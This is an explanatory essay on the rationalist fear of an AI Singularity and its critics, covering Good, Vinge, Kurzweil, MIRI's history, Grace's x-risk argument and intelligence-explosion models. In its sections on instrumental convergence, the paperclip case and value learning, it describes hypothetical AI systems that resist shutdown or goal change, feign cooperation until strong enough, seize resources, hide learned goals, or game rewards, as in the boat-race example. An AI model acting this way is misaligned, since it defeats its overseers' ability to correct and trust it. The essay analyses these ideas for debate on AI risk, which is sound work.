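# The Rationalist Fear of an AI Singularity and the Critics Who Point to Markets, States and Corporations

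## The rationalists, the Singularity and artificial general intelligence

In June 2023 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi published *Behold the AI Shoggoth*, an essay in The Economist about fear of artificial intelligence (AI) in part of the technology world. Farrell and Shalizi (2023) wrote that an "influential community of Silicon Valley rationalists" fears that humanity is close to a "Singularity" and will create an inhuman "artificial general intelligence" that displaces or even destroys it. Their reply, quoted in Language Log's *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, was that people have lived with inhuman powers for centuries, namely the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy.

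The rationalists are the people who gathered around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist of AI, the website he started, LessWrong, and a group of related blogs. They study how human judgement goes wrong and how to correct it, and their name has no connection to Descartes. They are only loosely a Silicon Valley group, since much of their discussion happens online and their oldest institute is in Berkeley, some way north of the Valley. The fear that AI will displace or destroy humanity covers two different outcomes, since a displaced humanity would survive but no longer run anything. How soon this might happen is a separate question, and someone could think such a machine a century away and still dread it.

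### What the Singularity is

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical chapter on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, explains that the function here is the rate of progress. Suppose a technology x improves in proportion to its present level, so that dx/dt = kx. The solution is the ordinary exponential, x = x₀e^(kt), which becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. If the growth rate itself also rises with the level, so that dx/dt = kx², then x = x₀/(1 − kx₀t), which reaches infinity at a definite time, t = 1/(kx₀). Physical limits would intervene long before then, but this second curve does have a mathematical singularity. Kurzweil, the Singularity's best-known proponent, draws the exponential curve, which has none.

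The idea of the Singularity is older than the name. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), often dated 1965 from its volume's copyright, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was hopeful on the whole, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but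 nobody did.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) found Good too comfortable about the condition that the machine be docile. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the paper at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued that whichever came first, progress would then run at the new mind's speed. He compared this to evolution, where animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind as far beyond people as people are beyond animals would bring a similarly large change,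 at which point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered human extinction one possible result, and perhaps not the most frightening one.

Vinge was unusually willing to give dates that could prove him wrong. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, so his window has about four years left. He also wrote that if his prediction failed, hardware progress would level off early in the new century, leaving very powerful machines that never woke up. The result would be a golden age, but also an end of progress.

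Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term "Singularity", but Vinge reports an earlier use. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a 1950s conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. To Vinge, von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considers superhuman intellect essential to the idea. Farrell and Shalizi, who write of an industrial Singularity, are closer to von Neumann.

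Most people learned the word "Singularity" from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who now works at Google. Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) credits him with popularising it in 2005 for the idea that people and machines will merge. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil bases his case on exponential growth. Thirty steps of one make thirty, but thirty doublings make about a billion. He predicts human-level AI by 2029, robots the size of blood cells that connect the brain to remote computers in the late 2030s, and a millionfold increase in human intelligence by 2045, which he calls the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes an earlier version in which the increase was a billionfold. A smooth exponential curve has no special point, so the 2045 date depends on the level of intelligence Kurzweil picked. His forecasting record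 is also disputed. In 2010 he rated his predictions 86 percent accurate, but some independent estimates were much lower.

### Three claims under one word

Yudkowsky grew impatient with talk of the Singularity long before the critics did. In a September 2007 blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), then called the Singularity Institute, he sorted such talk into three schools and separated a modest core claim from a strong claim in each.

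The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technology feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to the near future. Its strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. The core claim of Vinge's school, the event horizon, is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being that intelligent oneself. The third school, the intelligence explosion, belongs to Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that intelligence makes technology, so a technology that improves intelligence improves its own source. Its strong claim is that this loop goes critical like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off on average more than one further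 improvement of similar size.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong ones conflict. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can see beyond that arrival. It also contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which progress would have outpaced the curve by then.

The fear of a Singularity does not depend on Kurzweil's curves, which supply dates but no reason to expect harm. The strong version of the event horizon claim is a problem for the fear, because if nobody can know what a superhuman mind will do, extinction is no easier to predict than paradise. The fear depends on the core of the event horizon claim, that minds greater than ours are possible. The classic form of the fear also requires an intelligence explosion, which would leave people no time to notice a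 mistake and correct it.

It is less clear how much of the strong claim the argument needs. In arithmetic terms, each improvement in the chain reaction leads to r further improvements of equal size. If r is 0.9, one initial improvement yields 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, in all, and the process dies out even though the feedback loop is real. If r is above 1, only physical limits bound the total. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects Yudkowsky's long 2008 exchange on the question with the economist Robin Hanson. Both expected very fast change eventually, but Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump inside one project and Hanson expected a gradual process spread over many. Yudkowsky has since come to think that ordinary improvement by human researchers might produce a big enough leap without any self-improvement.

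Forethought's later paper *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three versions of the loop, in which AI improves only software, improves chip design as well, or also takes over chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, and AI will probably automate it first. The production loop is slower because factories have to be built. An explosion in software alone could therefore be hard to see from outside, while one that depended on chip plants would involve visible construction.

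Yudkowsky's post also names a fourth meaning, "apocalyptism", which he finds more annoying than confusion among the other three. It is the impression, picked up third-hand from a newspaper, that some nerds expect an unspecified huge event and have made a religion of it. He has a point about keeping the meanings separate, because evidence that Kurzweil's exponential trends are slowing does not count against Good's loop.

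### General intelligence, superintelligence and language models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, unlike a chess program, which beats everyone at just one. Definitions vary widely in how much ability they require. Kurzweil's requires an AI that can do "everything that any human being can do", which taken literally means equalling the best specialist in every field. OpenAI's charter sets the bar at most economically valuable work, a standard that depends on what work people pay for. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Good's earlier term for it was "ultraintelligent machine".

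Vinge distinguished between weak and strong superhuman intelligence. A mind like ours running a million times faster would be "weakly" superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He thought most people who speculate about superhuman intelligence assume the weak kind without saying so.

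*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that a variety of advanced capabilities could make AI systems a threat to human existence even if the systems are not AGI, let alone superintelligent. If that is right, the rationalists' fear depends less than it seems to on whether a given model counts as AGI.

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, set off the present argument. An LLM is first trained to predict text. Engineers split a vast body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give the model a sequence of them. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

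After the first stage trains a model to produce text that resembles existing text, reinforcement learning trains it to get results. The model produces whole answers or carries out whole series of actions. Human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, then score the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This second stage brings language models closer to what Good, Vinge and the young Yudkowsky, who wrote before LLMs existed, had in mind, which was machines that work towards outcomes.

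### From the extropians to the laboratories

The rationalists descend from a Californian movement of the late 1980s. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who took part in it, describes its history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of Extropy Magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and at first they were also libertarians. One of More's founding principles was "spontaneous order", free-market economists' term for order that nobody planned. Their email list mattered more than their conferences. *A double feature on the Extropians* lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among its prominent members. Charles Stross, the novelist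 who later called corporations slow AI, read the list for years and took many of the ideas in his novel *Accelerando* from it, according to More's recollection in Roots of Progress.

Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" when he was seventeen. Most of the dates below come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. On 27 July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It operated from the Atlanta area until it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. According to MIRI's own history, its purpose was to speed up the arrival of AI smarter than people.

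Within about three years he had reversed himself, though exactly when his view changed is a little unclear. The institute already referred to a "Friendly" AI in its first tax filings, and Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treats benevolence as something that designers have to build in. But in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) he writes that he had accepted friendliness as a consideration without believing that failure could really happen, because he assumed that a Singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong. Late in 2002 he worked out what his 1997 designs would have done and concluded that they would have killed everyone, including him. He decided that he should stop and say aloud that he was not ready to write code.

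One reader commented on the essay that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who solved friendliness first would probably not be the first to build AGI. The comment appears to be Shane Legg's, since another reader's reply attributes it to him. Legg co-founded DeepMind two years later.

The rationalists' focus on rationality came partly out of the AI project. In 2003 Yudkowsky told his mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily, and in February 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong. That same year, the institute called the site a key venue for its recruitment. This history partly explains why a community devoted to clear thinking is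 so preoccupied with AI.

Bostrom gave the concern a base in academia. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, hoping for a more respectable movement than the extropians', and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the university closed in 2024. His book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on AI theory, credits Yudkowsky and "more importantly" Bostrom with bringing the worry into the mainstream media. The physicist Stephen Hawking signed a warning in April 2014, and Elon Musk soon gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, as *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records.

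The same circle helped start the companies that now build the AI systems it fears. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2005–06 and joined its board of advisers. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in 2010, and Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI, which opened in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, invested in DeepMind and led the first large funding round of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sat in on a 2011 call at the start of an exchange between Tallinn and a charity evaluator about the institute's work. Not all of these ties are substantial,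 and some, like Amodei's presence on the call, show little more than acquaintance with the ideas.

### Those who fear it and those who welcome it

For some years the two camps shared the Singularity name and appeared together at the Singularity Summit. In December 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By that August its web domain had also passed to Singularity University. MIRI now holds that the default outcome of building superintelligence is human extinction, and it wants all AI development to stop until someone has worked out how to give such a system humane aims. Kurzweil tells people worried about competing with AI for survival that it is "not an alien invasion" and is evolving from within us.

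Outsiders have often missed the split. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer admits that a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he took Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. Scholars also group the camps together. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) discusses LessWrong and Nous Research, a firm that bills itself as "The AI Accelerator Company", as parts of one network of related communities. This grouping is reasonable as a description of who shares a vocabulary, but it is a poor guide to what anyone wants done, since an accelerator company is very unlikely to ask for a halt to AI development.

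The two camps don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, either. MIRI's proposed halt is conditional, and Vinge, who professed technological optimism, wrote that he would sometimes rather view these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. Both camps accept that machines can far surpass people and that almost everything will change when they do, so an argument that machines will never get that far counts against both. Kurzweil could readily accept an argument that such machines would be easy to control, but it would remove MIRI's reason for calling for a halt.

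## The argument that a machine intelligence would displace humanity

The people who expect AI to displace or destroy humanity have set out their reasons in books, papers and a great many blog posts, and the versions differ. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, wrote down the common core in order to look for holes in it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives it three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, which here means human extinction or something about as bad):

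1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system will probably be goal-directed.
2. If the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad as an empty universe by human lights.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her argument covers machines well below Good's ultraintelligent machine. The last step assumes that such systems could take control of the future away from people. Without that premise, a machine with terrible goals is merely a nuisance. Grace describes two ways this could happen. AI might destroy humanity quickly, using technology or strategy that people can't match, or it might gradually gather power and resources because it is better at getting them, which could displace people without destroying them.

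*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this argument from one in which people misuse AI to make pathogens or chemical weapons. The misuse argument doesn't require a machine with its own goals, so nothing below supports or weakens it.

The argument needs every step to hold, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives a probability of 80 percent to each of the three steps and to the premise about power, each given the earlier ones, should put the conclusion at about 41 percent. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

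### Systems that pursue goals

Grace lists three reasons to expect goal-directed systems. Businesses will pay for them, because a system that works out for itself how to reach an objective saves its owner the planning. Training might also produce goal-directed behaviour that nobody asked for. The third reason is a family of "coherence arguments" from decision theory. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and oranges to apples, and will pay a penny for each trade up. A trader can lead it from apple to orange to banana and back to apple, leaving it with its original apple and three pennies fewer. According to the coherence arguments, a system that avoids every such loss must behave as an expected utility maximiser, which scores all outcomes on one scale and always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average score.

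The coherence arguments are probably the weakest of the three. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate for philosophers by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, reports work by Bales and by Elliott Thornley. They find the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility less straightforward than simple versions of the arguments assume. Grace points out that a system could try to repair its circular preferences and fail, because revaluing one fruit to remove one inconsistency may create another.

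Grace's main objection is that "goal-directed" covers too much. The term applies to a thermostat that keeps a room at 68 degrees, and also to a machine that would buy research laboratories and build a mining empire to do the same, but only the second threatens anyone. In between, she imagines what she calls weak pseudo-agents, such as a household robot that runs on an enormous set of rules of the form "if the body is in the hallway, move north". The robot could tidy a house reliably without any tendency to look for new ways to tidy or to make itself more single-minded. Customers might well prefer it. If maximisers are as hard to live with as the argument claims, they will cause small disasters for their owners long before a large one, which gives firms a reason to build something tamer.

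Joseph Carlsmith, whose 2022 report Bales and colleagues discuss, argues on the other side that systems that pursue goals competently do well at complicated real-world tasks, so engineers will either build goals in on purpose or produce them by training systems on such tasks. Bales and colleagues cite Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn a chatbot into an assistant that pursues objectives, as an example of building them in. Grace also concedes that firms will probably choose more agency than is good for society, since other people bear part of the harm. How far today's models already act as agents is a separate dispute. Carlsmith's argument gives good reason to expect that future systems will pursue goals, but rather less reason to expect that they will pursue them without limit, which the second step requires.

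### Intelligence without good aims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it is a reply to the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that destroying humanity is wrong. The name comes from geometry. If intelligence and final goals are the two axes of a graph, nearly every point on the graph is a possible mind. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

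The thesis depends on what Bostrom means by intelligence, which is skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains normally unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Monday. Parfit considers this irrational, and he may be right, but the man could still be a superb planner. Bostrom argues that, similarly, even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would grasp and obey, a machine could lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still be extremely good at achieving its aims.

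Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the thesis for this narrow kind of intelligence but deny that the narrow kind is dangerous. As Bales and colleagues summarise their view, a machine could threaten humanity only if it had a richer general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its own goals and revise them, and a machine that reflected in this way would not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals and changing them. This is a good reply, because Müller and Cannon would have to explain why reflection would change a machine's goals when it has not changed those of tyrants.

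A more serious limit is that orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, while the second of Grace's steps concerns which are probable. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose objection Bales and colleagues also report, notes that the goals of real systems will come from human intentions, training materials and technical constraints, so they will not be drawn at random from all conceivable goals. Orthogonality therefore removes the reassurance that intelligence brings goodness with it, but it provides no estimate of how often things go wrong.

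### Survival and resources as means to almost any end

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, concerns the things an agent pursues as means. For a wide range of final goals, he argues, some intermediate goals make success more likely, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal.
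- Goal-content integrity, or keeping the same final goal, because a future self with a different goal would stop working towards the present one.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Better technology, because it turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resources, because matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

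Bostrom argues that a machine that places no value on its own survival would still have a reason to avoid being switched off, provided its goal lies in the future.

Bostrom qualifies each item. An agent might change its own final goal to make a promise others can trust, and an agent with good advisers may not need to be clever. Resources are worth hoarding only when the agent can easily get and use them. The thesis is strongest for a superintelligence without rivals. Bostrom says competition between several superintelligences complicates it in ways people don't yet fully understand.

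Other philosophers have tested the list item by item. Peter Salib argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it could not be sure of controlling its improved successor's goals, the same problem people face with AI. Dmitri Gallow finds the case plausible for some of the subgoals but not for others. Bales and colleagues object, fairly, that Gallow's negative results assume an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Goertzel criticizes defenders of the displacement argument for making the same assumption.

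Grace herself objects that taking over the universe would help with most of her goals, including finding good romance, but is so expensive and difficult that she never considers it. It might be much easier for a machine, but the argument works only if it is so much easier that an absurd plan becomes the best one for most goals. Pointing out that resources are useful does not show this.

### The paperclip case

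Bostrom's best-known example combines the two theses. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he briefly describes a well-meaning team that makes a big mistake in designing a goal system and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. The later paper supplies most of the intermediate reasoning.

The machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It is an excellent planner, and it will try to become more capable because a better planner will find better ways to make paperclips. It won't drop the goal on reflection, and it will resist anyone who tries to change it, because it judges any change by the goal it has now, and a version of itself that cared about something else would make fewer paperclips. While people are stronger than it is, cooperating with them may be the best policy, so the machine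 may look perfectly safe. Bostrom warns that it would behave well only while doing so served its goal. Its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to get more paperclips by getting rid of people.

People are a potential threat to the machine because they might interfere, and their bodies, cities and farmland consist of matter it could turn into paperclips or machinery for making them. The machine converts the Earth first and then growing portions of space.

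The intelligence in this argument is inhuman in the sense that human welfare has no place in its goal, positive or negative. Unlike a cruel person, it doesn't hate anyone or take satisfaction in human deaths. It treats people as it treats rock, except that people may try to switch it off. Bostrom thinks a machine could be further from us in this respect than a space alien, because an alien would have evolved and would probably care about food, injury or offspring. For the same reason, he warns against reading human motives into machines, whether hopeful or sinister.

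Whether a machine would try to seize the planet can depend on whether its goal has an upper limit. Suppose the machine expects to make a billion paperclips if it obeys its owners. An attempt to seize the planet has a one in a million chance of success, and would yield 10²⁰ paperclips if it succeeded and none if it failed. The attempt is worth 10¹⁴ paperclips on average, a hundred thousand times as much as obedience, so a maximiser will make it. Now suppose that paperclips after the first billion count for nothing. The attempt is worth only a thousand paperclips on average, so the machine obeys.

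Bostrom argues that giving a machine a limited goal may not limit the resources it uses. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each further check adds a little less certainty than the last, but if the machine has nothing better to do and checking has no relevant downside, it never stops. The example works only for a machine that maximises its probability of success, however small the gain. A machine that needed only a 99.9 percent probability would stop once it reached that level. Whether training produces the first kind of machine or the second is again Grace's question about maximisers.

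### Getting human values into a machine

Nobody plans to build a paperclip maximiser, so the argument also needs a reason to think that people who try to give a machine good goals will fail. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. He got exactly what he asked for, but his request left out most of what he wanted.

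Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which modern training can produce the same gap. The first is reward misspecification, in which the training signal rewards something other than the intended behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a sensible stand-in for winning. The system learned to steer in circles, collecting points indefinitely without winning the race. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the system learns a habit that fits it only in training. Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a system to gather virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields for protection from the monsters, and it kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they were useless.

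Neither failure hurt anybody, and the designers could see both. They are evidence that training can instil the wrong target, but not of how bad the wrong target would be in a more capable system. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the claim that human value is "fragile". He argued that if a designer captured everything people care about except their dislike of boredom, the machine might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated for ever.

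Grace doubts that leaving out a whole value, such as boredom, is the right sort of mistake to worry about. A human face without a nose looks badly wrong, and a child who draws from memory may well leave out the nose, but image generators that learn from photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone who writes down human values from memory could forget boredom, while a machine that learns values from many examples might get them slightly wrong in many places without missing any altogether. People already live with others whose values differ somewhat from their own, so what matters is whether the machine's values are close enough to ours.

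Grace acknowledges a weak point in her analogy. Anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose, but a system's goals may be hidden. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and behaves as its trainers want until they release it, while its actual goal could be any distance from the one they intended. A model may also know in great detail what people value and not act on it, as a fraudster knows what honesty is. Grace's argument is persuasive for systems whose trainers can check what they have learned, but it barely applies to a system that conceals what it has learned.

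### Whether machines could overpower people

Introductions to AI risk often say that humans rule the other species because they are more intelligent, so something more intelligent would rule humans. Grace thinks this is the wrong explanation for human success. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from what other people discovered and passed on, and from banks, trade and communications that let strangers cooperate. An AI as clever as one human would start with about as much power as Alice, unless it also had access to these things.

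A machine somewhat cleverer than John von Neumann would be a remarkable colleague, but one should not expect it to invent by itself what a whole society invents. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. The machine might also have no legal rights, money or allies. If its owners collect the income from its work, it doesn't become powerful merely by being productive. Grace adds that intelligence seems to be only a modest advantage even among people, since the cleverest are rarely in charge.

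One answer to these objections is that AI systems need not be alone. Once a capable system exists, copying it costs very little, and Bales and colleagues list large numbers as a route to power separate from great ability. A hundred thousand copies could take on a project the size of the Manhattan Project, if they could work together. They could also absorb most of what humanity has written down, and Grace's best guess is that AI would be better than people at using that knowledge and at coordinating. People may also hand over power voluntarily, for example when an army gives AI control of its drones. These replies defend the premise, but they move the danger from one brilliant machine to a large population of machines with a place in the economy and the state. People would then have more chances to notice trouble, unless everything happened very fast.

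Grace also substitutes "corporation" for "AI system" throughout the argument and finds that the argument proves too much. This objection now has its own literature.

### How fast ability could grow

The speed of the change depends on the intelligence explosion, and here Bostrom offers a formula. In *Superintelligence* he writes that the rate of improvement in a system's intelligence equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance:

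dI/dt = O/R

Optimisation power, O, is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, R, is how strongly the system resists improvement. People supply all the effort at first. After a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system, so O rises as the system's intelligence, I, rises. He expects R to stay level or fall, partly because a project can buy more hardware and feed its system more of what humanity has written. He gives no units for these quantities, and Bales and colleagues stress that he treats the formula as a heuristic.

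It still helps show what the forecast depends on. In the following cases, ability (I) starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, ability grows at a fixed rate, dI/dt = k. If the system supplies effort in proportion to its ability and recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt = kI. If each improvement also makes the next one easier, so that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to ability, then dI/dt = kI². The second equation gives exponential growth like Kurzweil's, and the third gives a true mathematical singularity.

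| Year | dI/dt = k | dI/dt = kI | dI/dt = kI² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | no finite value |

All three curves begin at the same point with the same speed. After ten years one has doubled, one has not quite tripled, and the third has gone to infinity. After one year they differ by about one percent, a difference too small for any existing measure of machine ability to detect. Early data will therefore be little help in telling which curve the world is on. If k is 1 a year instead of 0.1, even the ordinary exponential multiplies ability about 22,000 times in ten years, so the absence of a singularity would reassure few people.

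In a technical paper on Good's thesis, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much minds improve when mental labour is put into improving them. The philosopher David Chalmers relies on a similar assumption in his version of the argument, in which human-level AI leads to AI that surpasses most people, and then to AI far beyond the human level. His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers himself considers that returns might diminish instead. Bales and colleagues ask why anyone should think proportionality more likely than diminishing returns, and they find that neither side has made a fully convincing case.

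Proportionality also makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts that can be multiplied, like length. If we can only rank systems by intelligence, no formula of this kind has a definite meaning. In the exponential case, for example, someone who measured ability by the logarithm of I would see the same machine improve at a constant rate. A claim about an explosion therefore has to be about something measurable, such as how long a research project takes.

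Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, attacks the denominator. Bostrom doesn't consider that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, and Benthall thinks it plausibly would, because a system would find the easy improvements first and have to search longer for each later one. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in a straight line with ability, then

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

As A becomes large, the constants b and d stop mattering and the growth rate settles at a/c. Ability then grows steadily, with no explosion, even though the machine keeps improving itself.

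Benthall then looks for tasks where recalcitrance must be high, and he picks prediction because an intelligent system can do hardly anything without it. He models a predictor as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it as data come in. Such a reasoner can compute its revisions more accurately until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its starting probabilities, because these are by definition whatever it believes before seeing the data. Its only other way to improve is to get better data, which must come from the world. A program that only rewrites its own code therefore soon reaches the limit of how well it can predict, and Benthall concludes that people who worry about AI should turn to policy on access to data and storage.

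The conclusion is stronger than the model allows. A perfect system can't improve, but that doesn't show how close any actual system is to perfection. Bostrom also never confined the process to code. He expects low recalcitrance partly because a system could buy hardware and read the internet. Benthall's more modest point is better supported. He argues that an explosion depends on the costs of chips and data outside the machine, and those costs may well rise.

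Ted Chiang, the science fiction writer behind the film *Arrival*, objects to the idea of self-improvement itself in *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, a 2021 essay for The New Yorker. He asks what the process would look like in people, using IQ because believers in an intelligence explosion seem to assume that a single number can measure intelligence. Someone with an IQ of 300 would work out how to raise a person from 300 to 350, the person with 350 would work out how to get to 400, and so on. Chiang sees no reason to think intelligence works that way. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130, and none of them has found a way to raise someone else's from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier.

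Chiang takes a second example from programming. An optimising compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a machine can run, and makes the resulting program run faster. If it is used to compile itself, the new copy runs faster but produces the same output as before. Compiling it again brings no further gain, and to get a better compiler someone has to think of a better design. Chiang does believe in recursive self-improvement, but he thinks it happens in civilisation as a whole, where many people build on one another's discoveries and tools.

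Chiang's IQ comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody can copy a brain a thousand times, alter each copy slightly and keep the best, as AI engineers do every day with something like this method. The compiler is a better example because it is software, and it shows that a program may be able to work on itself and gain almost nothing. But a compiler only translates designs, and rationalists worry about a system that comes up with them. Chiang's claim about civilisation is also compatible with their scenario, since a large group of AI systems that share results and build on them would have the feature that he says a lone genius lacks. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply that accepts most of his essay, qualifies the essay's title by saying that computers won't make themselves smarter if people leave them to their own devices, a condition that doesn't hold at present.

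### The case in 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave the argument its current popular form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They claim that if anyone, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with methods like today's and with today's level of understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They are confident about the outcome but say much less about when or how it would happen.

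The book changes the argument's account of goals. In the paperclip case, a team chooses a bad goal and the machine pursues it faithfully. Yudkowsky and Soares think that modern developers don't get to choose, because engineers grow a model through training and nobody can tell from the resulting numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweetness and later invented sweeteners with no calories. Someone who knew only what selection rewarded could hardly have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would likewise end up with strange preferences, related to its training in some complicated way, and that a world full of flourishing humans would be the best way to satisfy hardly any of them.

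They also argue that trial and error would not help, because engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody is left to correct the mistake.

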